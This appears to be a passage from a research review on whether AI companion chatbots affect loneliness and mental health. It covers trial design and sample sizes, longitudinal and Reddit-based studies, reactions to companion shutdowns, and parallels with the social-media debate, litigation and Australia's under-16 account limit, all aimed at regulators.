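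### Why the results differ

The most favourable results come from measuring people soon after they use a chatbot. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. In its week-long experiment with about 1,100 people, those who used a companion every day reported an average fall in loneliness of 16 points on a 100-point scale, according to To Vima. Li told 404 Media that people feel better if researchers ask them right after a chat, but in her own trial that relief did not lead to less loneliness after two weeks.

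The results of a trial depend partly on what chatbot use is compared with. Goutbeek (2026) argues in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* that the effects of companions depend on whether they replace time with friends and therapists or time spent alone and scrolling. A chatbot can therefore look helpful compared with doing nothing, neutral compared with a word game and poor compared with talking to a fellow student, without these results contradicting each other.

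The trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Fréget and colleagues are compatible, because a warm chatbot may be no worse for emotional health than a cold one even if daily personal conversations with either are worse than none. In the British trial, people who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, which points in the same direction as the French result. But they did no worse than people who had only one session, which points the other way. The French comparison deserves more weight because it is the randomised one.

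The right comparison for a regulator depends on the legal question. If a rule targets a particular feature, such as simulated affection, the company should compare versions of the product with and without that feature to find out whether it makes users dependent. To find out whether the product as a whole harms people, the company needs a control group that does not use it.

### How many people a trial needs

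Some of the null results come from trials that were too small. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 15.7 / d²

where d is the effect in SD units. The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d. An effect of 0.2 SD requires about 390 people per group. An effect of 0.05 SD requires 15.7 / 0.0025, or about 6,300 per group, because halving the effect quadruples the sample.

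The formula can also be solved for effect size. The last column below gives the smallest effect that each trial had an 80% chance of detecting, based only on the size of its groups.

| Trial | Length | Comparison | Result | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Life as usual | More loneliness and depressive mood | 0.05 SD |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Colder versions | No difference in emotional health | 0.15 SD |
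| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other modes of ChatGPT | No significant differences | 0.22 SD |
| Li and colleagues | 2 weeks | Journal | No difference in loneliness | 0.40 SD |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | No difference in loneliness | 0.45 SD |
| Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues | 5 weeks | Technology as usual | More attachment | 0.47 SD |

The Replika trial could easily have missed an effect several times as large as those Kirk and colleagues were looking for. The French trial, by contrast, could detect effects so small that few people would notice them, so a regulator would need to know how much lonelier people became, not only that the difference was statistically significant.

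Researchers can use a smaller sample if they measure everyone at the start and adjust for those baseline scores. Much of the variation in final scores exists before the trial begins, and the adjustment removes it. If baseline and final scores correlate at r, the required number falls to (1 − r²) times the original. A correlation of 0.7 would reduce the 6,300 people needed per group to about 3,200. Kirk and colleagues gained even more precision, with an interval for emotional health of ±0.05 SD, when groups of that size would give about ±0.10 without adjustment. Halving the interval is equivalent to quadrupling the sample, so a trial with equally stable scores could look for an effect of 0.05 SD with about 1,600 people per group.

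Even a small effect, such as 0.05 SD, can matter for a product with many users. Suppose 10% of people score above the cut-off for depression and a chatbot raises everyone's score by 0.05 SD. If scores are normally distributed, about 10.9% would then be above the cut-off, or 9,000 more people for every million users.

### Harms too rare for a trial

Suicide attempts and psychotic episodes present a different difficulty, because a trial may contain no cases at all. Suppose that none of 2,000 participants suffers a certain event. The true rate is not necessarily zero. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, statisticians look for the rate p at which a result of no events would occur only 5% of the time:

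(1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

The answer is about 3 in 2,000, or 1 in 670. At that rate, there would be about 1,500 events among a million similar users.

During every conversation in the British trial, participants could press a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. They used it only for technical problems, so none of the nearly 2,000 people reported psychological harm this way. This is reassuring about common, obvious distress in supervised adults. But if a chatbot caused a crisis in 1 of every 10,000 users, there would be an 82% chance that a trial of 2,000 people included none. To bring the upper 95% confidence limit on the crisis rate down to 1 in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 participants and no crises.

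Even that calculation greatly underestimates the number of participants needed. Crises also happen to people who never use chatbots, so once a few occur in a trial, researchers have to compare their frequency between groups. No realistic pre-release trial could show that a chatbot does not contribute to suicides.

### Obstacles to trials before release

These trials include few of the people whom lawmakers most want to protect. Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults, Fréget and colleagues studied French adults, and the average age in the MIT and OpenAI trial was 40. The participants closest in age to the 14-year-olds at the centre of the KIDS Act and the SAFE KIDS Act were first-semester university students. In the study by Chandra and colleagues, 57% of the active group reported a mental health condition, but having a condition is very different from being in an acute crisis.

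An ethics committee can let consenting adults use a warm chatbot for a month, but it could hardly let researchers assign suicidal teenagers to a version they suspect of making crises worse. Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by removing a suspected risk instead of adding one. For example, a company could stop its chatbot from pleading with users to stay, for a randomly chosen half of its existing users, and see whether they sleep better than the other half. This would work for an update to a product already on the market, but not for a first release.

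The safeguards that make a trial ethical can also make the product look safer than it is. Kirk and colleagues gave participants weekly debriefings and, at the end, advice about relationships with AI, neither of which ordinary users get. Guingrich and Graziano asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive, and Chandra and colleagues repeatedly reminded participants that researchers could read the conversations. Few people would confide in a chatbot under those conditions as freely as they would in private.

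Participants in the trials also used the chatbots only briefly each day. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, they averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Goutbeek puts the average for Character.AI at 93 minutes a day. A company's product could therefore pass a trial in which participants use it for ten minutes a day, even if many customers would go on to use it for an hour and a half.

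In the EU, medical-device law adds a further obstacle. According to Goutbeek, researchers who want to study a chatbot's clinical effects on psychiatric patients would have to treat it as a medical device, which requires registration and approval, even though the same patients can already use it at home. Goutbeek proposes letting academics and clinicians study such use without triggering the device rules, arguing that studying a legal use should also be legal. The obstacle concerns patients in particular; Fréget and colleagues were able to measure depressive mood in a general sample of French adults.

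Trials are also slow compared with the products they test. Kirk and colleagues collected data from early April to late June 2025, not counting the time for planning and analysis. Chandra and colleagues ran their study in the summer of 2024 and published it the following year. OpenAI later replaced GPT-4o, the model used in the MIT and OpenAI trial, with a newer one, then brought it back within days after protests from users who were attached to it. A company that updated its model every month could not run and analyse a four-week trial of one version before the next was ready.

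It would be more practical to use trials to study design features and faster tests to check each new model for those features. Kirk and colleagues have done part of this by linking levels of warmth to attachment in a trial and using automated scoring, which requires no participants, to place other models on the same scale. A regulator could then require a new trial only when a product fell outside the tested range or added a new kind of feature. This would work only if a given level of warmth has the same effect in a newer and more capable model as in Llama-3.1-70B, and checking that would take at least one more trial.

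## Following companion-app users over months

The longest of the randomised trials lasted five weeks, and participants used a chatbot because researchers asked them to. Friendships can take much longer to fade, and the heaviest users chose a companion for themselves. Researchers who follow such people for months can look for lasting harm, but they don't control who uses what, so they have to work out whether using a companion causes loneliness or results from it.

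*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, 168 of whom used AI for company. After adjustment for health, household and social contacts, these users scored 1.2 points lower than non-users on a three-item loneliness scale. Among the users, each extra point on a dependence scale was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness. A company could cite the first result and a critic the second, but a single survey can't show whether the AI use or the difference in loneliness came first.

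### A year with Character.AI users

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI in the United States, then surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. Everyone had used the app for more than a month before the first survey, and half had used it for more than a year. The study therefore leaves out people who soon stopped using the app, whether because it bored them or upset them.

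Participants rated six statements about their wellbeing from 1 to 7, covering life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support. The researchers also measured three aspects of use:

- Intensity: seven items, including daily time, how many chatbots the person could confide in, and whether they felt out of touch without them.
- Companionship: whether people used the chatbots for company, judged from their stated purposes and from their own descriptions of the relationship.
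- Self-disclosure: how readily they told the chatbots personal things.

Only the second survey included a question about how much time a day participants had spent with other people in person over the past week.

None of the three aspects of initial use had a significant direct link to wellbeing a year later, after the researchers controlled for initial wellbeing and for use at follow-up. The estimate for intensity was −0.03 SD (95% interval −0.13 to 0.06), so a modest direct link is still possible.

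The researchers did find indirect links. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later (a coefficient of 0.42), and more intensive use at follow-up was associated with slightly lower wellbeing (−0.08). Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of about −0.03, so by this route someone whose use was 1 SD above average at the start would end up 0.03 SD lower in wellbeing, roughly a move from the 50th percentile to the 49th. The indirect links for companionship and self-disclosure were both −0.02. The companionship link was no longer significant when the researchers used people's stated purposes instead of their descriptions.

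Chatbot use may also affect wellbeing by changing how much time people spend with others. More intensive use at follow-up was associated with less time in person (−0.17), and more time in person was associated with higher wellbeing (0.14). The product of the two is again about −0.02. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced contact mainly explains why heavier users have lower wellbeing. By their own figures, it seems to explain less than a third of the link, because −0.02 passes through time in person and −0.06 does not. The −0.06 was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that it is zero. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, it was −0.11 and significant.

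### Why the order of events is unclear

The second survey measured chatbot use, time spent with people in person and wellbeing at a single point in time, and at least three histories would produce the same answers. One user spends her evenings with a chatbot, stops seeing friends and becomes unhappy. Another becomes depressed, withdraws from his friends and then turns to a chatbot because it is easier to face. A third moves to a city where she has no friends, feels low and fills her time with a chatbot.

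As in the MIT and OpenAI trial, adjusting for starting scores doesn't account for later events, such as a depression that began in month eight and led to heavier use in month ten. The study also has no earlier measure of how much time users spent with people in person, so heavy users may have been seeing fewer people all along.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the timing mattered by replacing each person's use at follow-up with a simulated value for some point between the surveys, a weighted average of their two answers. The link with wellbeing stayed negative but weakened as they gave the first survey more weight. This would happen if chatbot use lowers wellbeing temporarily, or if people turned to chatbots because they had recently become unhappy.

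### The missing 63%

Of the original participants, 743 did not return. Most of them could not be contacted because about 60% of the original sample had left Prolific, the recruitment website. Roughly nine in ten of those still on Prolific took part again, so few people can have stayed away because they disliked the questions.

Those who left still differed from those who returned. The odds of returning were 37% lower for each standard deviation of additional intensity at the start, and 27% lower for each standard deviation of higher wellbeing. Simple comparisons between the surveys are therefore misleading. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, but because happier people were less likely to return, the average could have fallen even if nobody's life had got worse.

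Dropout can hide harm or exaggerate it. If an app harms 200 of its 1,000 heavy users, the true rate is 20%. If 20% of the harmed users and 40% of the others return for the second survey, it will include 40 harmed people among 360, or 11%. If the return rates are reversed, it will include 80 among 240, or 33%.

Zhang and colleagues used the Heckman correction, a standard method that estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results accordingly. It relies on assumptions about how people's reasons for leaving relate to their wellbeing, which nobody can check without finding the people who left. The researchers acknowledge that the correction cannot remove all of the bias.

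### Comparing people with themselves

With three or more surveys, analysts can compare each person with their own average. Two surveys aren't enough to tell a person's usual level from a temporary change. Suppose Nadia talks to a companion two evenings a week and usually rates her isolation at 4 out of 7, while Omar has no companion and rates his at 2. Comparing Nadia with Omar links companions with isolation, but she may have been lonely since school. Comparing Nadia with her own average avoids this problem. If she goes up to five evenings in spring and her isolation rises to 5 in summer, the change in use came first. If her isolation rises first, the companion is less likely to be the cause.

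This method removes the influence of anything stable, such as personality, upbringing or a lifelong illness, but not of things that change. If Nadia's closest friend moved abroad in spring, that could explain both her extra evenings with the companion and her later isolation.

The best data of this kind come from *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), a survey of adults in four Western countries over 12 months. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), 2,149 people answered at least one of four surveys, spaced four months apart, and 979 answered all of them. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they used chatbots socially, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

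Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more four months later, and that people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. Isolation and chatbot use may therefore each contribute to the other. But when they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, while chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

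Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that feelings of isolation shift fairly easily, whereas connection is closer to a stable view of oneself. That is plausible, but the study measured isolation with a single question, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. They did ask about major life events. Breakups tended to precede a loss of connection but not a rise in chatbot use, so breakups are unlikely to explain the pattern.

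Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, found a possible benefit after surveying 1,200 students in China three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. They also became more anxious about social situations, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. Hu's model accounts for each student's earlier scores but does not separate changes within a student from lasting differences between students. The study also measured how supported students felt, which may reflect their outlook as much as the chatbot.

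Researchers can also use Reddit posts to compare people with their earlier selves. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, identified 3,451 people who had written phrases such as "my Replika" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum. They matched these people with similar Reddit users who discussed general chatbots, discussed voice assistants or did not post about AI. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among Replika users. If the share of lonely posts rose from 4% to 6% among Replika users and from 4% to 5% among the others, the estimated effect would be one percentage point.

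After their first forum post, Replika users wrote more about other people, which earlier research links to better outcomes, but they also used more language associated with loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. They may have started using Replika before that post, however, and some may have joined the forum because they were already struggling. In February 2023, Replika also removed a feature that many users cared about, so anyone who first posted during the preceding year had that loss in their "after" period. Some of the distress may have come from losing the companion they knew rather than from having one.

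### When a companion changes overnight

Sudden product changes can serve as natural experiments because they affect all users at once, whether lonely or not. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. In response, the company removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning. Companions that had flirted with users the day before began replying "let's change the subject". In late March, the company let users who had joined before February switch back to the earlier version.

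De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, but this overstates the change in mood because people posted far more overall, and positive posts also rose, from 24 to 60. The share of posts that were negative is a better measure, and it rose by 11 percentage points. It fell by 1 point over the same period in 2022 and by 4 points around another Replika update in June 2023, so a seasonal dip in mood or a general dislike of updates is unlikely to explain the rise.

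The reaction fits what users said about their attachment. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing various things and to rate how much they would mourn each one. The average rating out of 100 was 64 for their companion, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand.

Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, extended this approach to 19 events, using 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums. They projected how each forum would have developed without the event, based on the 90 days before it and on three unrelated forums, then compared the projection with the 14 days after the event.

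| Type of language | Immediate rise in the odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 10.1% | 0.3% to 20.6% |
| Stress | 5.8% | 0.2% to 11.9% |
| Suicidal expression | 11.5% | −1.2% to 25.3% |

If software had previously classed 1% of posts as suicidal, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 1.1%. Changes that cut off part of the relationship, for example by removing a persona or romantic role-play, multiplied the odds of suicidal expression by a further 1.46 compared with changes that left the relationship intact. Loneliness rose more when companies gave users no help with the transition, such as a way to export their conversations. Stress began to ease within the two weeks.

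These averages probably overstate the effect of a typical update, because Do and colleagues generally included a change only if there was a record of users reacting badly, except where people lost access altogether. The researchers also measured forums rather than individuals, so a rise in suicidal language could mean that more people were in danger, or that people already in distress posted more often.

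Natural experiments in which users lose a companion show how attached they were, but not whether the companion had been good or bad for them, since people also grieve for good friends. These experiments also show that a safety measure can itself cause distress. In China, new rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026, and several providers restricted or retired companions that users had created. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, read 89 posts from the platform RedNote, with more than 3,400 comments and replies. Users saved their chat records and tried to rebuild their companions elsewhere, but found that the records did not always bring back the companion they knew. The study did not estimate how common these reactions were. A regulator that orders a feature removed could reasonably require advance notice and a way to export conversations.

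### Uses and limits for a regulator

Long-term studies can test whether an early score predicts later harm, which a regulator would have to know before using the score as a surrogate endpoint. The Character.AI results are a reason not to use intensity this way. Each additional SD of intensity at the start nearly doubled the odds that someone was still using chatbots a year later, but it did little to predict how their wellbeing would change.

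Nobody has yet done the same for a dependence scale with clinical outcomes. Researchers who try could fix one weakness of the Character.AI study by asking about time with friends in every survey, and reduce another by recording several ways to contact each participant.

Such studies might also identify the users most at risk, but so far the evidence on people with little human support is contradictory:

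- In Guangzhou, Chen and colleagues found that the gap in loneliness in favour of AI users was widest among older people with the fewest contacts.
- Liu and colleagues cite a large Japanese study in which the link between companion use and higher wellbeing was strongest among lonely people.
- In Hu's study, chatbot support predicted less loneliness among students with strong support from other people, but not among those with weak support.
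- Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions.

These studies differ in the age and culture of their users and in the type of product, any of which could explain the disagreement. Regulators have good reason to monitor isolated users closely, but not yet enough evidence to assume that companion apps harm them more than other users.

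As with the randomised trials, there is little evidence here about children, since the Character.AI study and the four-country study included only adults.

Regulators cannot use any of these methods to clear a product before release, because they all require people who have already used it for months. Even for a released product, the results may describe an older version. The Character.AI surveys ran from September 2024 to May 2026, and Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the company had changed its models during that period.

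## What the dispute over social media and mental health teaches

Researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether social media harms teenagers. Their evidence comes from questionnaires, surveys repeated over years and trials lasting a few weeks, and the same kinds of evidence now exist for chatbots. The two sides have often reached opposite conclusions from the same data, mostly because they used different measures or combined them differently.

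### Thousands of analyses of the same surveys

In January 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford University published an analysis of three large surveys covering 355,358 American and British teenagers. Earlier studies of such surveys had conflicted, partly because each survey has dozens of questions and researchers could choose among them after seeing the data. Orben and Przybylski instead used a method called specification curve analysis, in which they ran thousands of analyses that a reasonable researcher might have chosen and reported all the results.

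Suppose a survey asks teenagers about life satisfaction and loneliness, and about the time they spend on television, games and social media. A researcher can relate either wellbeing question to any of the three activities, which gives six analyses. In the invented results below, −0.10 would mean that teenagers whose use is 1 standard deviation (SD) above average score 0.10 SD below average on wellbeing.

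| Wellbeing question | Television | Games | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.12 |
| Loneliness (reversed, so higher is better) | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.16 |

A researcher looking for harm could publish only the −0.16, and one looking for reassurance only the 0.00. Specification curve analysis puts all six results in order and reports the median, −0.03. It also shows how much each choice matters. In this example, the result depends a lot on the activity and little on the wellbeing question.

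Real surveys offer many more choices. The US Youth Risk Behavior Survey had five questions on mental health, which researchers could average in 31 combinations. They could also measure technology use in three ways, score the answers in two ways, and choose whether to adjust for background. Multiplying these options gives the 372 analyses that Orben reports in *Improving Transparency*, a later version of the study. The British survey allowed more than 600 million analyses, so Orben ran a selection of 20,004.

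| Survey | Analyses | Median link, all technology | Median link, social media only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Risk Behavior Survey (US) | 372 | −0.035 | No separate question |
| Monitoring the Future (US) | 40,966 | −0.005 | −0.031 |
| Millennium Cohort Study (UK) | 20,004 | −0.032 | −0.056 |

Even using the largest median estimate for all technology use, a teenager whose use was one standard deviation above average would be at about the 49th percentile of wellbeing instead of the 50th. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in wellbeing, which Orben thinks is probably too little to justify changing policy.

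Orben also compared technology use with other factors in the same surveys. Eating potatoes had almost as strong a negative link with wellbeing in the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, and wearing glasses had a stronger one in the British data. In Monitoring the Future, listening to music had a negative link about 33 times as strong as technology use did. Few people would conclude that music makes teenagers miserable, since unhappy teenagers may listen to more of it. The same could be true of social media, so the strength of a link in these surveys does not show how much harm an activity causes.

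### Girls, heavy users and television

In their reply, *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020), Twenge, Haidt and colleagues argued that Orben and Przybylski had made six choices that were each defensible but together hid a larger link. One was to count television as digital technology. As in the invented survey, including an activity with almost no link to wellbeing pulls the median towards zero. Another choice was to analyse boys and girls together.

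Haidt (2023), in *Social Media is a Major Cause of the Mental Illness Epidemic*, reports that he, Twenge and two other researchers reran the analysis. Using the original analytic choices, they reproduced the original result, equivalent to a correlation of less than 0.05. When they looked only at girls' use of social media, the correlation was about 0.20.

A correlation of 0.20 explains only 4% of the differences between girls, but it can correspond to a twofold difference in rates of depression. Suppose that 10% of girls are depressed and that scores are normally distributed. About 13.5% of girls whose use is 1 SD above average would be depressed, compared with 6.5% of those whose use is 1 SD below. With a correlation of 0.05, the figures would be 10.9% and 9.1%. A regulator would understand a chatbot study better if the researchers reported cases per 100 users as well as the share of variation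 explained.

A single correlation also treats every extra hour of use as equally important. Twenge notes in *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012* that people who use digital media for about an hour a day are often slightly better off than those who use none, and that wellbeing declines with further use. Haidt cites an analysis of the same British survey in which depression was about twice as common among boys who spent five hours a day on social media as among boys who spent none, and three times as common among girls who spent five hours as among girls who spent none. One dataset can therefore contain a tiny average link and a large difference between the heaviest users and non-users.

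Deciding what to adjust for is harder. In the British survey, the median link was −0.068 without adjustment and −0.005 with it. Orben adjusted for factors including closeness to parents, time spent with the main carer and attitudes to school. If distant parents make a teenager both unhappy and keen on social media, this adjustment removes a false link. If social media draws the teenager away from her parents and she becomes unhappy as a result, it removes part of the real harm from the estimate. Researchers can't tell these cases apart if they survey people only once. Those studying companion apps face the same problem when they adjust for time spent with friends.

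The two camps have since moved closer on the size of the link. Haidt notes that Orben's own 2020 review put the correlation between social media use and wellbeing at between −0.10 and −0.15 for boys and girls together. The camps still disagree about what causes the link. In *The great rewiring* (2024), a review of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, Odgers writes that when studies find links over time, they suggest that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or differently. Haidt instead expects earlier use to predict later problems (*Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*).

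*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, a recent Australian study, supports Haidt on the order of events. It used annual surveys of 1,195 young people in Melbourne. Among those who used social media for more than two hours a day, an estimated 6.3 more in every 100 had high depressive symptoms a year later than among those who used it for less than an hour (95% interval 2.7 to 9.9). The estimated risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13. The researchers call the increase small, but if social media caused it, about one in every 16 heavy users would have high depressive symptoms as a result. Problems that the surveys did not cover, such as trouble at school, could explain part of the increase.

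The difference between girls and boys is also less consistent than Haidt's account suggests. *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents*, based on a British cohort, found a stronger link with depression in girls than in boys, but no such difference for anxiety.

### Reported and recorded time

Most of these studies rely on people's own estimates of how much time they spend online, and these estimates are poor. Orben compared teenagers' general estimates with time diaries and reports in *Discussion* that the two did not correlate strongly. Diaries also depend on what people write down, but a 2021 meta-analysis by Douglas Parry and colleagues compared estimates with automatic logs and found a correlation of only about 0.38.

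Random errors of this size would make a real link look much weaker. If the true correlation between time on social media and depression were 0.20, a study using such estimates would find about 0.20 × 0.38, or 0.08. But if unhappy teenagers overestimate their time online more than happy ones do, the errors are not random, and the link will look too strong. Nobody can correct for this without logs from at least some participants.

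Chatbot companies record the exact length of every conversation, which would solve this problem. The bigger problem is that length doesn't show how people used the time. An hour on Instagram could be spent on messages from a best friend or videos about extreme diets, and an hour with a chatbot varies just as much. A study that added Tom's time coding to Leila's nights on a companion app and called the total "chatbot use" would repeat the mistake of counting television and social media together.

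### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

To test for causation, economists have paid people to leave social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had a random group of users deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone, and their wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations.

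A much larger trial followed before the 2020 presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 adult Facebook users and 15,585 adult Instagram users. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of the users on each platform $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Because everyone had agreed to leave for a while, both the six-week and one-week groups knew the study was about quitting, so their expectations were less likely to explain a difference between them.

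At the end, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks. Emotional state was 0.060 SD better in the group that left Facebook for six weeks than in the group that left for one, and 0.041 SD better in the same comparison for Instagram. After the researchers corrected for the many other outcomes they tested, the Instagram result did not meet the significance threshold they had set in advance.

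For comparison, the researchers cite an average improvement of 0.27 SD from psychological interventions, and a decline of 0.37 SD in a different measure of young Americans' emotional state between 2008 and 2022. Leaving Facebook therefore helped about a fifth as much as the average psychological intervention. Taken at face value, effects of this size explain only a small part of the decline among young Americans.

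These averages may hide large differences between people. Further analysis suggested that women under 25 accounted for most of the Instagram effect and people over 35 for most of the Facebook effect. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, so the results are tentative and need testing in another trial. A chatbot trial could name the groups of most concern beforehand, such as 13-year-olds or people who are already depressed, and recruit enough of them to estimate the effect on each group.

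The trial also tested something narrower than life without social media. People who left Instagram spent all of the time they saved on other apps, so the trial mostly compared Instagram with those apps. They also left individually. Haidt argues that a 12-year-old girl who quit in 2015 might have felt worse because her friends were still organising their lives on the platform, even if they would all have been better off quitting together. A trial that removes people one at a time cannot detect that kind of harm.

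This problem should be smaller for chatbots, because someone who deletes a companion app doesn't lose touch with her classmates. But some of it remains, because a pupil who has never used a chatbot may find that nobody confides in her if most of her class confides in chatbots.

The election study gives another reason to prefer trials. When the researchers applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the results were wrong in unpredictable directions. A regulator therefore can't correct surveys by assuming that they always exaggerate harm or always understate it.

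### One set of experiments, two conclusions

In 2024, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments on social media and found an average effect of about 0.09 SD, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch then sorted the same experiments by length. Breaks from social media of less than a week tended to leave people feeling no better or worse, while breaks of several weeks tended to help.

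Their explanation is that heavy users go through withdrawal, feeling bad for the first few days of a break and better later. Haidt had noticed a similar pattern in studies that follow people over time. By his 2023 count, only 1 of 7 studies with intervals of a week or less found that social media use predicted later problems, compared with 24 of 33 with intervals of a month or more. Sorting studies after seeing their results makes it easier to find a pattern that is due to chance, so this evidence is weaker than a trial designed to test the idea. But the explanation is plausible, and more useful than a single average of short and long breaks.

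If the same is true of companion apps, short trials could be badly misleading. Suppose a company takes its app away from a random half of its users for five days, and those users become lonelier. The company could cite this as proof that the app relieves loneliness, when it might equally be a sign of dependence. Measuring users' loneliness every week for a month or two would help to tell these apart, since loneliness caused by withdrawal should fade.

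Expert reviews have been cautious about whether social media causes harm. In December 2023, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. It still recommended common design standards for platforms and better access to company data. Odgers similarly rejects the claim that social media is driving an epidemic of mental illness but calls for considerable reforms to the platforms.

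### Verdicts and company research

Courts began deciding cases about the harms of social media while researchers still disagreed about them. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). She said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. A judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

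Thousands of similar lawsuits are still pending, but most of those chosen for trial since March have ended without a verdict. In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). A second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers' depression, anxiety and eating disorders, ended after Meta settled and then Snap did on 2 November (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026).

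These outcomes add little to the science. A settlement doesn't establish that a product caused harm, and a verdict about one woman can't show how many others were affected. But the outcomes do show that a company can be liable even if its product has an average effect close to zero, because a jury decides whether the company was careless and whether this harmed a particular person. A chatbot provider whose only evidence is a reassuring average could also be liable.

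The lawsuits have also drawn attention to companies' unpublished internal research. Court filings made public in November 2025 describe a 2020 Meta project called Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. The plaintiffs allege that Meta buried the findings, while Meta says it stopped the project because the method was flawed. A one-week study in which everyone knows who has quit has obvious weaknesses, but outside researchers had no chance to judge them.

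Internal figures can also sound worse than they are. A slide leaked in 2021 stated that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The figure covered only girls who already had such issues, so the share of all girls was smaller. Publishing the full study, with its questions and sample, would have let others correct the misreading years earlier.

The election study shows what outsiders can do with a company's cooperation. Meta put invitations at the top of users' feeds and deactivated the accounts itself, and the researchers also had internal data. The sample was about 20 times as large as the biggest earlier experiment's. The independent academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. But Meta had to agree to all of this first. Chatbot companies hold even more revealing data, since their logs include what users confide as well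 as how long they stay. A regulator that relies on voluntary cooperation will see only what the companies choose to share.

### Australia's age limit

In December 2025, Australia began requiring major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Researchers at the University of Newcastle surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the law took effect and three months afterwards. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms. Between 15% and 19% of adolescents had used a fake account. Daily use was stable among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16. If use would otherwise have risen among 14- and 15-year-olds too, the law reduced their use by somewhat more than the recorded fall.

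Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) describes a study with a similar result. The share of children with accounts fell from 52% to 42%, but eight in ten were still using social media. Holt's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (2026) reports no statistically significant change in their use of AI chatbots, so there is no sign yet that the law pushed children towards chatbots.

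These evaluations measured whether children stayed off social media. They did not measure whether mental health improved, and an early improvement would be almost impossible to detect. Suppose leaving social media improves a child's emotional state by 0.06 SD, as leaving Facebook did for adults, and one child in ten leaves. The average would rise by 0.006 SD. By the formula for trial size given earlier, detecting that would take about 436,000 children in each of two groups. A survey that finds no change in teenage depression next year would therefore not prove that social media is harmless. The government compares the limit to minimum drinking ages (iTnews, *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*, 2026). Many teenagers evade those too.

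### Did regulators act too late or too early?

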